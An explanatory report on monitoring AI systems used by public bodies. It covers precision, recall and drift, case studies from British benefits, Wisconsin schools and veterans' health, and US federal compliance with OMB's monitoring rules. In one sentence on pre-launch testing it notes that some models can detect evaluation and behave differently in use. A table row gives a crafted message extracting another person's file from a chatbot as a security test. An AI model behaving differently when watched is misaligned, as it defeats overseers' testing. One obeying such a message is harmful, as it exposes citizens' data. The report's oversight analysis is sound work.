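# Does monitoring keep government AI systems trustworthy and effective?

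## What do "trustworthy" and "effective" mean for a government AI system?

Public bodies use AI systems to select benefit claims for review, score the risk that a child will come to harm, read medical scans and answer citizens' questions. Monitoring these systems means measuring how they behave after launch, continuously or at intervals, and a growing number of rules require it. A system is trustworthy if people have good reason to rely on it, and effective if it achieves the public purpose that the agency adopted it for. A system can be one without the other, but an agency that measures only one can easily believe it has measured both.

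A housing benefit tool in Britain was less accurate in general use than in its pilot. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used claimants' age, gender, number of children and type of tenancy to mark some claims as high risk, and council staff then contacted those claimants to check their details. In the pilot, 64% of the marked claims were wrong, so the DWP put the tool into general use. The Guardian reported in *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) that the share then fell to 37% in 2020–21, 34% the next year and 37% the year after. More than 200,000 people had correct claims reviewed, and about £4.4 million was spent on checks that saved no money. The tool did not use AI or machine learning, but in 2023 the DWP expanded its use of AI for the same kind of work in universal credit, another benefit.

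### Deployment, monitoring and oversight

Deployment is the period when a system is in real use, even partially, so a pilot on live claims counts. This definition follows *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also known as AI 800-4. The report defines monitoring as "any type of measurement" of a system after deployment begins. This very broad definition includes both an automatic alarm that runs every minute and a clerk who rechecks fifty cases each spring.

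Oversight is the wider arrangement of people, duties and powers for judging a system and, if needed, correcting or stopping it. It relies on information from monitoring. The DWP had three years of review results, so monitoring in the broad sense took place. Whether anyone with power over the tool acted on those results is a matter of oversight. An audit is an examination against stated criteria by someone who does not run the system. The boundary between audit and monitoring is not fully settled. Participants in NIST's workshops asked what the difference was, and Rao and colleagues left it as an open question.

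The six categories of monitoring come from 87 papers and three workshops in April and May 2025, one of them for federal agency staff. The public-sector examples below are illustrations.

| Category | What it asks | What a public body might measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The share of flagged benefit claims that prove wrong, month by month |
| Operations | Is the service steady across its infrastructure? | How often a tax office's chatbot times out in filing week |
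| Human factors | Is the system clear to the people who use it, and is its output good? | How often child-protection staff override a risk score, and why |
| Security | Can attackers break or misuse it? | Whether a crafted message makes a benefits chatbot reveal another person's file |
| Compliance | Does it follow the law and the agency's own rules? | Whether a police face-matching tool searches only the databases the law allows |
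| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether a school warning system moves help away from poorer districts |

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. Operations and compliance came up least. Workshop participants spent a larger share of their remarks on human factors than the papers did, while the papers focused more on security. In government, the participants' emphasis is probably the better guide, because an official often handles the system's output before it reaches the citizen.

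Effectiveness has no row of its own. Rao and colleagues restrict their scope to the system and the components it interacts with directly, which is reasonable for a first overview of the field. But a benefits tool can keep working "as intended", in that it produces risk flags at the usual rate, while the agency does not know whether the tool makes its benefit payments more accurate.

An executive order of 29 September 2026 directs US federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "AI". Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions remain unchanged for now. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still say AI.

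### What makes a system trustworthy

Trustworthiness is the set of properties that make reliance on a system justified. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, offers a list of them, and its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines seven characteristics:

- **Valid and reliable.** There is objective evidence that the system meets the requirements of its particular use, and it goes on performing as required for a given time under given conditions.
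- **Safe.** It does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
- **Secure and resilient.** It withstands attacks and unexpected events, and where it cannot, it degrades gracefully.
- **Accountable and transparent.** People who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs, which they often need in order to seek redress.
- **Explainable and interpretable.** Someone can say how the system arrived at an output and what the output means for the task at hand.
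- **Privacy-enhanced.** It protects people's control over their data and limits what others can observe or infer about them.
- **Fair, with harmful bias managed.** NIST looks for bias in institutions and society, in data and computation, and in the way people read the output.

NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other characteristics, and relates accountability and transparency to all of them. A transparent system may still be inaccurate or unfair, but these faults are hard to detect in an opaque one. The characteristics can also conflict. When data are sparse, for example, a technique that protects privacy can reduce accuracy, and may reduce it more for some groups than for others. Monitoring can measure that loss, but it can't determine whether the added privacy justifies it. NIST says that decision depends on the values at stake in each case. NIST also describes trustworthiness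 as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", so a high score on one characteristic doesn't make up for a low score on another.

The list may change because NIST is revising the framework. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Removing the references to diversity, equity and inclusion would presumably affect the text about fairness most.

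Public trust is people's willingness to rely on a system or on the body that runs it, whether or not the system deserves it. It can differ from trustworthiness, although NIST blurs the distinction a little by calling trustworthiness "a social concept". The figures on the housing benefit tool came out after a civil liberties group requested them under freedom of information law. Until then, claimants' feelings about the tool could hardly have reflected how well it worked. A sound system can also lose the public's trust because of a scandal about a different one.

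### A worked example: 100,000 benefit claims

Assessing validity requires numbers. In a hypothetical example, an agency receives 100,000 benefit claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its system flags 800 of the fraudulent claims, but also 5% of the 99,000 honest ones, or 4,950.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
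| Total | 5,750 | 94,250 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of all true cases that the system flagged: 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that it flagged rightly: 800 out of 5,750, or about 14%. So the system catches four frauds in five and mistakes only one honest claim in twenty, and still about six out of seven people it flags have done nothing wrong. There is no malfunction here. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, and a small error rate on a very large group produces more flags than a high success rate on a tiny one. In general,

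$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

where $r$ is recall, $f$ is the share of honest claims that the system flags and $p$ is the share of all claims that are fraudulent. With $r = 0.8$, $f = 0.05$ and $p = 0.01$ this gives 0.139. Plain accuracy, the share of all claims that the system sorts correctly, is close to useless for such a task. Here it is 94.85%, and a system that never flagged anybody would score 99%.

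The table depends on ground truth, the correct answer for each claim, which a real agency never has in full. It learns the truth about the claims it investigates, which are mostly the flagged ones. That is enough to calculate precision. To estimate recall, the agency would also have to investigate unflagged claims, and since only 200 of those 94,250 are fraudulent, a random sample of 1,000 would turn up about two. The DWP's 64% and 37% are both precision figures, so they don't measure how many wrong claims the tool missed.

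Many systems output a probability instead of a yes or no. For these systems, calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, matters too. Suppose the agency's screen displays "14% risk of fraud" beside each flagged claim. That is well calibrated because about 14 in 100 of these claims are fraudulent. If the screen displayed "80%" beside the same claims, precision and recall would not change, but the official reading it would greatly overestimate the chance that a claimant had committed fraud.

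Drift is a change over time in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and outcomes, that can make a system worse even though the model itself hasn't changed. Suppose the model treats irregular earnings as a warning sign, and many more honest claimants then take up casual work. If the system now flags 10% of honest claims, or 9,900 of them, precision drops to about 7% while recall stays at 80%. If fraudsters instead learn to report steady earnings, and the system catches 500 of them rather than 800, recall falls to 50%.

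### Accurate outputs, better decisions, better outcomes

All these measures concern the system's outputs. To know whether the system is effective, an agency also has to ask whether officials make better decisions with it and whether those decisions improve anything for the public. The obvious way for decisions to help the public is through action. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) points out that in schools, predicting a pupil's results does not improve them unless somebody then provides tutoring, money or some other help.

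The same 5,750 flags can lead to different outcomes at the invented agency, depending on how it uses them. If it has staff for only 1,000 reviews and picks them at random from the flags, it will find about 139 frauds, however good the recall was. If it instead stops payment on every flag without checking, 4,950 honest claimants lose their income. The DWP used to routinely suspend claims flagged by its AI fraud detector, but stopped after complaints from claimants and elected representatives. This made a false alarm much less harmful without any improvement in the model.

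Much therefore depends on human oversight, in which an official reviews the system's outputs and can override them. Its best-known weakness is automation bias, the tendency to follow an output despite available evidence that it is wrong.

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System is the clearest example of a system that produced accurate outputs but was not shown to improve outcomes. From 2012 to 2023, the state used it to estimate pupils' chances of graduating from high school on time, based on more than 40 facts about each pupil in grades 5 to 8. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) found that it sorted pupils well. Nearly 97% of those it rated low-risk graduated on time, against 70% of those it rated high-risk. They then carried out an impact evaluation, a study that estimates a system's effect by comparing what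 happened with what would have happened without it. The system assigned risk categories by dividing a continuous score at fixed cutoffs, so they could compare pupils just above and just below a cutoff. A high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 5%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2% to 12%, so the true effect may well be zero.

Perdomo and colleagues suspect that any gain the scores could have produced was lost because schools lacked the guidance and resources to turn a score into help. That is plausible but hard to check because, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes, nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response to the scores. The paper also notes that schools had no prescriptive guidance on how to act on them.

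Perdomo and colleagues also suggest that individual scores may never have been needed. Facts about schools and districts predicted dropout nearly as well, and a tenth of the state's dropouts came from five schools. On their analysis, sending help to struggling schools would have done at least as much for graduation rates, at lower cost. They warn against applying this finding to very different places such as New York City. The finding still helps clarify effectiveness, which is how far using a system achieves its purpose compared with not using it. The alternative to the system may be a cheaper rule that anyone can understand, rather than doing nothing.

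Conversely, a programme may do some good even when its model's outputs look very poor. The US Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET programme uses a model each month to estimate each patient's risk of suicide over the next 30 days. It flags the top 0.1%, about 6,800 patients a month in 2021 according to *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*, and clinicians then contact them and review their care. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction* reports that the model's precision for death by suicide is 0.05%, or one flagged patient in 2,000, and its recall is under 2%.

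Much of this comes from how rare suicide is and where the cut-off is set. *Addressing Suicide in the Veteran Population* summarises early validation studies that found a suicide rate 30 to 60 times higher among the veterans the model picked out. But even a group with 60 times the average rate accounts for only 6% of the deaths if it makes up one patient in a thousand.

*Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) studied 173,313 people before and after the programme began. *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) summarises that evaluation as documenting fewer non-fatal suicide attempts but no association with deaths by suicide. How much precision an agency should demand depends on what happens to the people it flags, so the programme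 should not be dismissed on precision alone. A clinician's call to a veteran who was in no danger does little harm and may be welcome, unlike a fraud inquiry into an honest household.

The housing benefit tool comes closest to being both effective and untrustworthy. In 2021–22, about two-thirds of its flags were false alarms, yet each pound spent on full reviews of suspect claims returned £2.71 in savings. By the Treasury's arithmetic, that is a success. But the tool's precision was far below what the pilot had promised, and its performance figures emerged through an information request. The £2.71 is also the return on the reviews, and the tool deserves credit only for savings beyond what reviews of claims chosen another way would have produced. Nor does the figure include the time and worry of people whose claims were in order. The seriousness of those harms is disputed. The information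 commissioner looked at algorithms in 11 local authorities and reported no evidence of harm or financial loss to claimants, while Big Brother Watch, the group that obtained the figures, sees a threat to the rights of people who are often already disadvantaged.

### Why tests before launch cannot settle the matter

The DWP did test its tool first. The Guardian gives no cause for the later shortfall, which could have happened without any fault in the model. The invented agency's system, with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, would have a precision of 64% on a pilot group in which 10% of claims are wrong, but only 37% on a population in which 3.5% are wrong. These error rates are made up, so the match with the DWP's figures is luck, but a pilot on an unusually error-prone batch of claims could produce a drop of this size. Claimants' circumstances could also have changed, or council staff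 could have checked less thoroughly than the pilot's reviewers, and precision figures alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

A test also takes place before anyone has adapted to the system. Officials have not yet learned to rely on it or ignore it, and fraudsters have not learned what it looks for. Rao and colleagues add some reasons that apply especially to generative AI, which produces text or images. The same input can produce different outputs, so a good answer in a test does not guarantee a good answer next week. Real users also ask things that no tester thought of, and some models can detect that they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use.

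Ground truth can also take years to get. Wisconsin scored children in grades 5 to 8, so it took at least four years to learn whether a given child graduated. Testing the system on past pupils can replace that wait only if schools and families stay much the same. Once schools act on the scores, their actions also change the outcomes. If a flagged pupil gets extra tutoring and graduates, the record looks like a false alarm, just as it would for a flagged pupil who was never at risk.

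## What must public bodies check after launch, and do they?

Tests before launch leave many questions unanswered, so several governments now require public bodies to keep checking AI systems while they use them. The US rule is the easiest to assess because federal agencies must publish whether they follow it. Many have not shown that they do, and when the deadline passed in April 2026, several large departments had published nothing new about their compliance. Most of what agencies have published is their own account, which outsiders have rarely checked.

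### What the US rule requires

The rule is a 2025 memorandum to agency heads from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. The memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), does not cover AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from its safeguards.

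The safeguards apply only to high-impact AI. This is AI whose output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as people's rights, safety, or access to jobs, housing and public services. OMB lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. The list includes detecting fraud against government services and assessing a patient's risk, so the invented benefits tool and the veterans' suicide model would presumably both start out as high-impact. An official can remove a use from the category by explaining in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why it does not meet the definition.

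For each high-impact use, an agency must do seven things:

1. Test the system before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks. An agency that cannot see a supplier's code or model has to test from outside, for example by sending queries and studying the answers.
2. Complete an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, costs and likely effects on people's rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews it, and an official signs to accept the risk.
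3. Monitor the system in use.
4. Train the staff who operate it, and repeat the training periodically.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits the harm if something goes wrong.
6. Give the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public comment on the system, and use what they say.

Monitoring here means testing and periodic human review, "where feasible". Agencies must look for harm to the system's performance and security, including anything that may break laws on privacy, civil rights or civil liberties. They must also design the monitoring to detect unforeseen circumstances and changes to the system, its data or the context of its use, which would include drift. But OMB doesn't specify what to measure, how often to check or what result requires action, so an agency that checks very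 little could still plausibly claim to comply.

The rules address effectiveness mostly through the impact assessment, in which the agency must state the benefit it expects compared with its existing process. The agency must update this assessment periodically. Chief AI officers must also set up ways to measure whether high-impact systems remain effective. The monitoring clause itself covers adverse impacts rather than benefits.

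An agency must safely discontinue a high-impact use that does not follow the minimum practices. If a system performs below "an appropriate level", the agency must have a plan to suspend it until the problem is fixed, and must stop using it altogether if it cannot properly reduce the risk. The agency decides what level is appropriate. Under such a rule, the British department would have had to act on its housing benefit tool's loss of precision only if it had set a minimum in advance.

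Agencies can also legitimately skip some or all of the safeguards. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified it. Where possible, the agency should still apply the practices and let people opt out. For other uses, the chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer has to justify each waiver in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

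Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they followed the practices. OMB can ask to see the documents, but the memorandum gives the public no enforceable rights against an agency.

### How other governments divide the work

The European Union's AI Act splits monitoring between a system's provider, which develops it or puts it on the market, and its deployer, the organisation that uses it. For high-risk systems, which include many used in public benefits, policing and migration, the provider must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, and the deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. A deployer that has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and tell the provider and a national regulator. The deployer must also report serious incidents.

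As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, but gave systems already used by public authorities until August 2030 to comply. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the first date to as late as December 2027.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. Departments use a questionnaire to assign each system one of four impact levels. Higher levels have stricter requirements, such as expert peer review before launch, but departments must monitor outcomes on a schedule at every level.

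Australia's technical standard for government AI has the most practical guidance of these rules on how to carry out monitoring, with specifics that M-25-21 lacks. Under its Statement 37, agencies should decide in advance which results will trigger an alert, how serious each alert is, who receives it and how. They should also write a guide to which part of the system needs updating when a given problem appears.

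The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, published an accountability framework in 2021. Its four principles are governance, data, performance and monitoring (Harris, 2025, *Veterans Affairs*). Three of the five monitoring practices track inputs, outputs and performance to see whether results are as expected. The other two assess whether the system is still useful as laws, goals and conditions change, and whether to expand it. The framework therefore comes closer to checking effectiveness than OMB's monitoring clause does, but agencies don't have to follow it.

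| Rule | Who monitors | What triggers action | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-21 | The agency | A missing safeguard, or performance below a level the agency chooses | A reviewer inside the agency; OMB on request |
| EU AI Act | The provider over the system's life; the deployer in use | Signs of a risk to health, safety or rights; a serious incident | National regulators |
| Canada's directive | The department | Scheduled reviews of outcomes; changes to what the system does | Peer reviewers before launch at higher levels; the Treasury Board |
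| Australia's standard | The agency | Alert thresholds that the agency sets in advance | Statement 37 names no outside checker |
| GAO's framework | The agency | Unexpected results; changed laws, goals or conditions | Auditors who use it as their criteria |

In all five cases, the organisation that chose the system and wants it to succeed will usually be the first to notice a problem. The EU's rule has the strongest requirement for that organisation to tell an outsider.

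### What agencies had done by the deadline

The public evidence on US compliance comes from use case inventories, lists in which agencies describe how they use AI. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), nine questions about risk management apply to high-impact uses only once they are fully deployed, so agencies can leave them blank for pilots and systems still in development. The monitoring question is whether there is "a process to conduct ongoing monitoring" for adverse impacts, and agencies do not have to report what they measured or found.

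The Brookings Institution, a think tank, found 3,611 AI uses in the 2025 federal inventories, 445 of them high-impact (*Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*, 2026). More than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required risk information. Brookings counted "in process" answers as lacking, which is fair because the systems were already in use. But the figure includes any use with an incomplete answer, so a use with eight safeguards in place and one unfinished counts the same as a use with none.

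The Brookings count also mostly describes the position before the deadline. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts 215 of the 445 high-impact uses at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which added its answers only in April. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, asked 28 agencies that month what they had done. Its report *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* says the VA had filled in all nine fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. The VA had retired four others or moved them back to development. If Brookings repeated its count with the VA's new answers, the share with gaps would probably be much lower.

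Other agencies' answers varied. The Department of Labor told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements, and listed one remaining high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from records. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the monitoring protocols were unfinished and no independent review had taken place. The State Department gave no information about appeals for either of its two remaining high-impact uses.

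The Department of Energy reclassified two deployed uses as not high-impact, which removed the need for any safeguards. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system, and its one deployed high-impact use still did not meet all the requirements. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had posted no update and did not answer FedScoop's questions.

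The agencies had more than a year to prepare. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that many of the safeguards carried over from a Biden-era memorandum, so agencies had been working on them since March 2024. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had been running at reduced capacity for more than 50 days because of a partial government shutdown. Darrell West of Brookings did not accept that as an excuse, since the department knew the date was coming.

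Hardly any agencies used waivers. FedScoop describes one for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, but the Department of Energy lists that tool as not high-impact, so it needed no waiver. Waivers may be rare because the alternatives are much easier. A chief AI officer has to recertify a waiver every year, while the safeguards no longer apply to a use that the agency reclassifies as not high-impact.

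OMB's combined data file is probably a poor guide to the position after April. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent register rebuilt from that file in August 2026, lists monitoring as established for 40 of the 445 high-impact uses, in progress for 87 and not stated for 318. Those 318 uses (71.5%) include pilots and unfinished systems that did not have to answer, so the figure does not measure non-compliance. The total of 40 is also surprisingly low if the file includes the VA's 90 completed entries.

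Other evidence suggests that later answers are missing. Government Executive dates the file's last update to 14 April, but the spreadsheet in the EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) is dated 4 May. Sorelle Friedler, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, complained in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that the VA's entries had less detail on risk management than the year before. That would make sense if OMB had used the VA's earlier version. This isn't proof, since some of the VA's April answers could themselves read "in progress". For now, each agency's own latest inventory is the safer source.

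### What has happened since

DHS published its update in July 2026, more than three months late. DHS matters more than most departments because of how it uses AI. For example, its Mobile Fortify app lets immigration officers photograph a person and compare the face with government records. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used the app since May 2025. In January 2026, ICE still had no finished impact assessment, no monitoring protocols, no fail-safe and no way for a misidentified person to appeal. OMB's deadline had not yet passed, so ICE could lawfully keep using the app. After 3 April it needed the safeguards or a valid exemption, but the public could not tell until July whether DHS's high-impact systems met this requirement.

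The July inventory filled in most of the missing answers, but FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) also found changes that are hard to interpret. ICE moved a licence plate tool, in operation since September 2025, back to pilot status without explanation and deleted its answers on safeguards, which had all been "in-progress". Customs and Border Protection (CBP) reclassified a mobile identity tool for travellers as not high-impact without giving a reason, and deleted its earlier answers. A translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use since June 2025, although the January inventory listed it as not yet deployed.

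ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. The new rule may have prompted this, or the score may not have been useful, as Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings speculated to FedScoop. The inventory gives no reason, so the retirement cannot count as a success for monitoring. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

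The tax inspector general found documents on testing for only one of the five high-impact AI uses it examined at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) (FedScoop, *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, 2026). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires an impact assessment before a high-impact use is deployed. The IRS agreed to complete the assessments for uses it had already deployed by November 2026, seven months after the deadline. The agency has hundreds of uses of AI and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them (Cohn, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, 2026).

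The Small Business Administration (SBA) published its first inventory in March 2026, although it had used machine learning against loan fraud since at least 2021. FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* describes GAO's criticism of the delay. The inventory listed no high-impact uses. In September the SBA's inspector general pointed to a pilot that looks for fraud in pandemic loans and was missing from the inventory. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that managers did not regard the pilot as high-impact, even though it might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, with good reason, because OMB's list of high-impact uses includes detecting fraud against government services. The SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to improve how it identifies high-impact uses.

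### What an answer in the inventory proves

An agency that leaves a field blank in the public inventory may still be monitoring its system. Agencies may withhold details if the law allows it, and the person filling in the form may not know the answer. Checks may also go unrecorded. IRS managers and data scientists told the inspector general that they had carried out the data quality checks but had not made it a priority to write them down. They may well have done the checks, but without a record of what the data looked like at launch, whoever takes over the system has little to compare next year's data with.

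A completed monitoring field in an AI inventory is also weak evidence that the monitoring works. An agency can truthfully report a monitoring process that tracks the wrong measure or raises alerts nobody reads. No one routinely verifies the entries, either. In 2024 GAO examined the two cybersecurity uses in the DHS inventory and found that one was not AI. DHS had no procedure for checking whether its entries were AI, which is much easier to check than whether monitoring works.

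The 90 completed VA entries show only that the department answered the questions. Having those answers on record makes it easier for an inspector general or a journalist to ask for the monitoring results behind a "yes". To show that the monitoring works, the VA would have to publish what it measured, how often, what it found and what it changed, but OMB does not ask for any of this on its form.

### When is AI "a principal basis" for a decision?

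These duties apply only to uses that count as high-impact. According to FedScoop, agencies determined that another 110 presumed high-impact uses were not high-impact, often on the grounds that the AI's output was not the principal basis for a decision. Brookings matched 207 uses that the Biden administration's rules had treated as affecting rights or safety. Most of these, 175, kept an equivalent label in 2025, while 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. Another eight uses gained the label. The matching covers only uses that kept the same name.

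There is a reasonable case for reclassification. Impact assessments and independent reviews take staff time, and an agency that applies them to every program its officials use will have less time for the systems that can cause serious harm. The two uses that the Department of Energy reclassified were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant, at one laboratory. OMB accepts that AI can be part of a high-impact process without being a principal basis for its result.

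The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, took this reasoning further in August 2026. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that OPM told agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is usually not high-impact, although decisions about federal employment are on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact. OPM argues that an official who independently reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the AI's work has supplied the justification for the decision. OPM thinks agencies have been too cautious and that avoiding AI harms hiring.

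Critics reply that a tool can strongly influence a decision without making it. Anex-Ries welcomed the clearer guidance but objected that, under OPM's reading, AI could summarise and assess a candidate and recommend what to do without the minimum safeguards. Friedler doubts that officials can reliably tell whether an output is a principal basis for a decision. She would instead ask whether the output plays any part in the decision-making process, which is easier to answer but would cover many more systems.

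The memorandum's wording gives the critics some support. It refers to "a" principal basis, so there can be more than one, and it allows a system to be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". Agencies also apply the test inconsistently. Brookings found that ICE removed uses from the high-impact category because their output was not the principal basis for a decision, while CBP, in the same department, kept uses in the category while noting that their output was not the sole basis. Two Department of Justice offices gave opposite classifications to what appears to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend.

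OPM's argument also has a gap when a tool selects which cases an official sees. Even if an official at the invented benefits agency reviews every flagged claim with complete independence, the tool alone has determined which households face an inquiry and which frauds nobody examines. The same is true of a hiring tool if managers read only the applications it ranks highest. In such cases, the official's review justifies the final decisions about the people selected, but not how they were selected.

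For the cases an official sees, OPM's reasoning is sound if the review is as independent as OPM assumes. There is reason to doubt that it is, because reviewers sometimes follow a system's errors and agencies are short of staff. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts. An agency could test the assumption by having officials judge a sample of cases without the AI's output and comparing their decisions with those made with it. But OMB's monitoring duty no longer applies once an agency has decided that a tool is not high-impact, so the agency may never collect the evidence that would show whether that decision was right.

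## How does monitoring detect a failing system?

OMB tells agencies to look for changes in a system, its data and its context, but leaves the method to them. In most methods, the agency records what the system does, picks a period in which it worked acceptably, and compares later weeks with that period. It can compare inputs within hours. Comparing outputs with the correct answers is much more informative, but the agency learns those answers late, and never learns them for claims that nobody investigates.

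### Keeping records and choosing a baseline

For every claim, the invented benefits agency needs to store the inputs, the model's version, the score, whether the system flagged the claim, what the official decided and what any investigation found. Without the official's decision, the agency can't tell a bad score from a good one that an official overrode. It also needs the version, because otherwise it may blame claimants for a change caused by a supplier's update.

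Counting these records is enough to catch some serious faults. Suppose employers send the agency their workers' earnings, but a broken link stops half the records from arriving and the software enters the missing earnings as zero. The model would keep producing scores without crashing. But the daily count of incoming records would drop by half, and anyone who checked it would see the problem that day.

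To detect less obvious changes, the agency needs a reference period to compare against. A pilot is a poor choice if its claims were unusually error-prone, and so is a single month if claims vary with the seasons. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, suggest predicting the normal value for the time of year and tracking only the difference from it.

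*Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) points out that a good reference period is stable by definition, so it contains no examples of drift to help the agency decide how much change should raise an alarm. The agency has to set that level before it has seen a failure. It also has to decide how many days of new data to pool. A 30-day window gives steadier figures than a single day, but just after a change it still consists mostly of cases from before the change.

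### Comparing new inputs with old ones

Banks have long used the population stability index (PSI) to check whether loan applicants still resemble the people on whom they built a credit model. The agency sorts claims into categories and calculates

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of claims in category $i$ during the reference period and $q_i$ is the share now. If nothing has changed, the index is zero. The table works it out for two changes at the invented agency: a rise in casual work among claimants, and the broken link to half the employers.

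| Earnings | Reference share | After rise in casual work | Adds to PSI | After broken link | Adds to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 45% | 0.005 | 75% | 0.101 |
| Steady | 40% | 35% | 0.007 | 20% | 0.139 |
| Irregular | 10% | 20% | 0.069 | 5% | 0.035 |
| Total | | | 0.081 | | 0.275 |

By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.10 needs no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 should be investigated, and one above 0.25 may mean the model needs rebuilding. The broken link would produce a PSI above 0.25. The rise in casual work would produce one below 0.10, even though the share of irregular earners has doubled. If the model treats irregular earnings as a warning sign, that doubling could halve its precision.

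The PSI thresholds come from a 1994 book on credit scoring and don't account for the number of cases. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, simulated samples of 50 cases in ten categories from a population that had not changed. The PSI still reached 0.25, the threshold for a rebuild, in about 24% of the samples. With 500 cases and a real shift of 0.1, it almost never reached 0.25. This second result is a weaker criticism of the thresholds, because a true value of 0.1 is at the bottom of the "investigate" band and isn't meant to trigger a rebuild. The false alarms in small samples are a real defect. A local office that sorted 50 claims a month into ten categories would get a false alarm about one month in four.

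*Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) sets out a correction based on earlier work by Yurdakul and Naranjo. With $n$ reference cases and $m$ new ones, the agency multiplies the PSI by $nm/(n+m)$ and compares the result with a chi-square distribution, which describes how large the result would get by chance. With three categories, it would exceed 5.99 by chance only 5% of the time. With 100,000 reference claims and 2,000 new ones, the rise in casual work scores about 159, so it is almost certainly not due to chance.

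The corrected test has the opposite weakness. With samples of this size, it would count a PSI of just 0.004 as significant, though an agency has no reason to care about so small a change. Potgieter and colleagues therefore propose choosing a tolerable shift in advance, such as five percentage points in any category, and testing whether the real shift exceeds it. Irregular earnings, for comparison, rose by ten points. This approach seems better for a public body because a manager with no statistical training can understand and debate a limit of five points.

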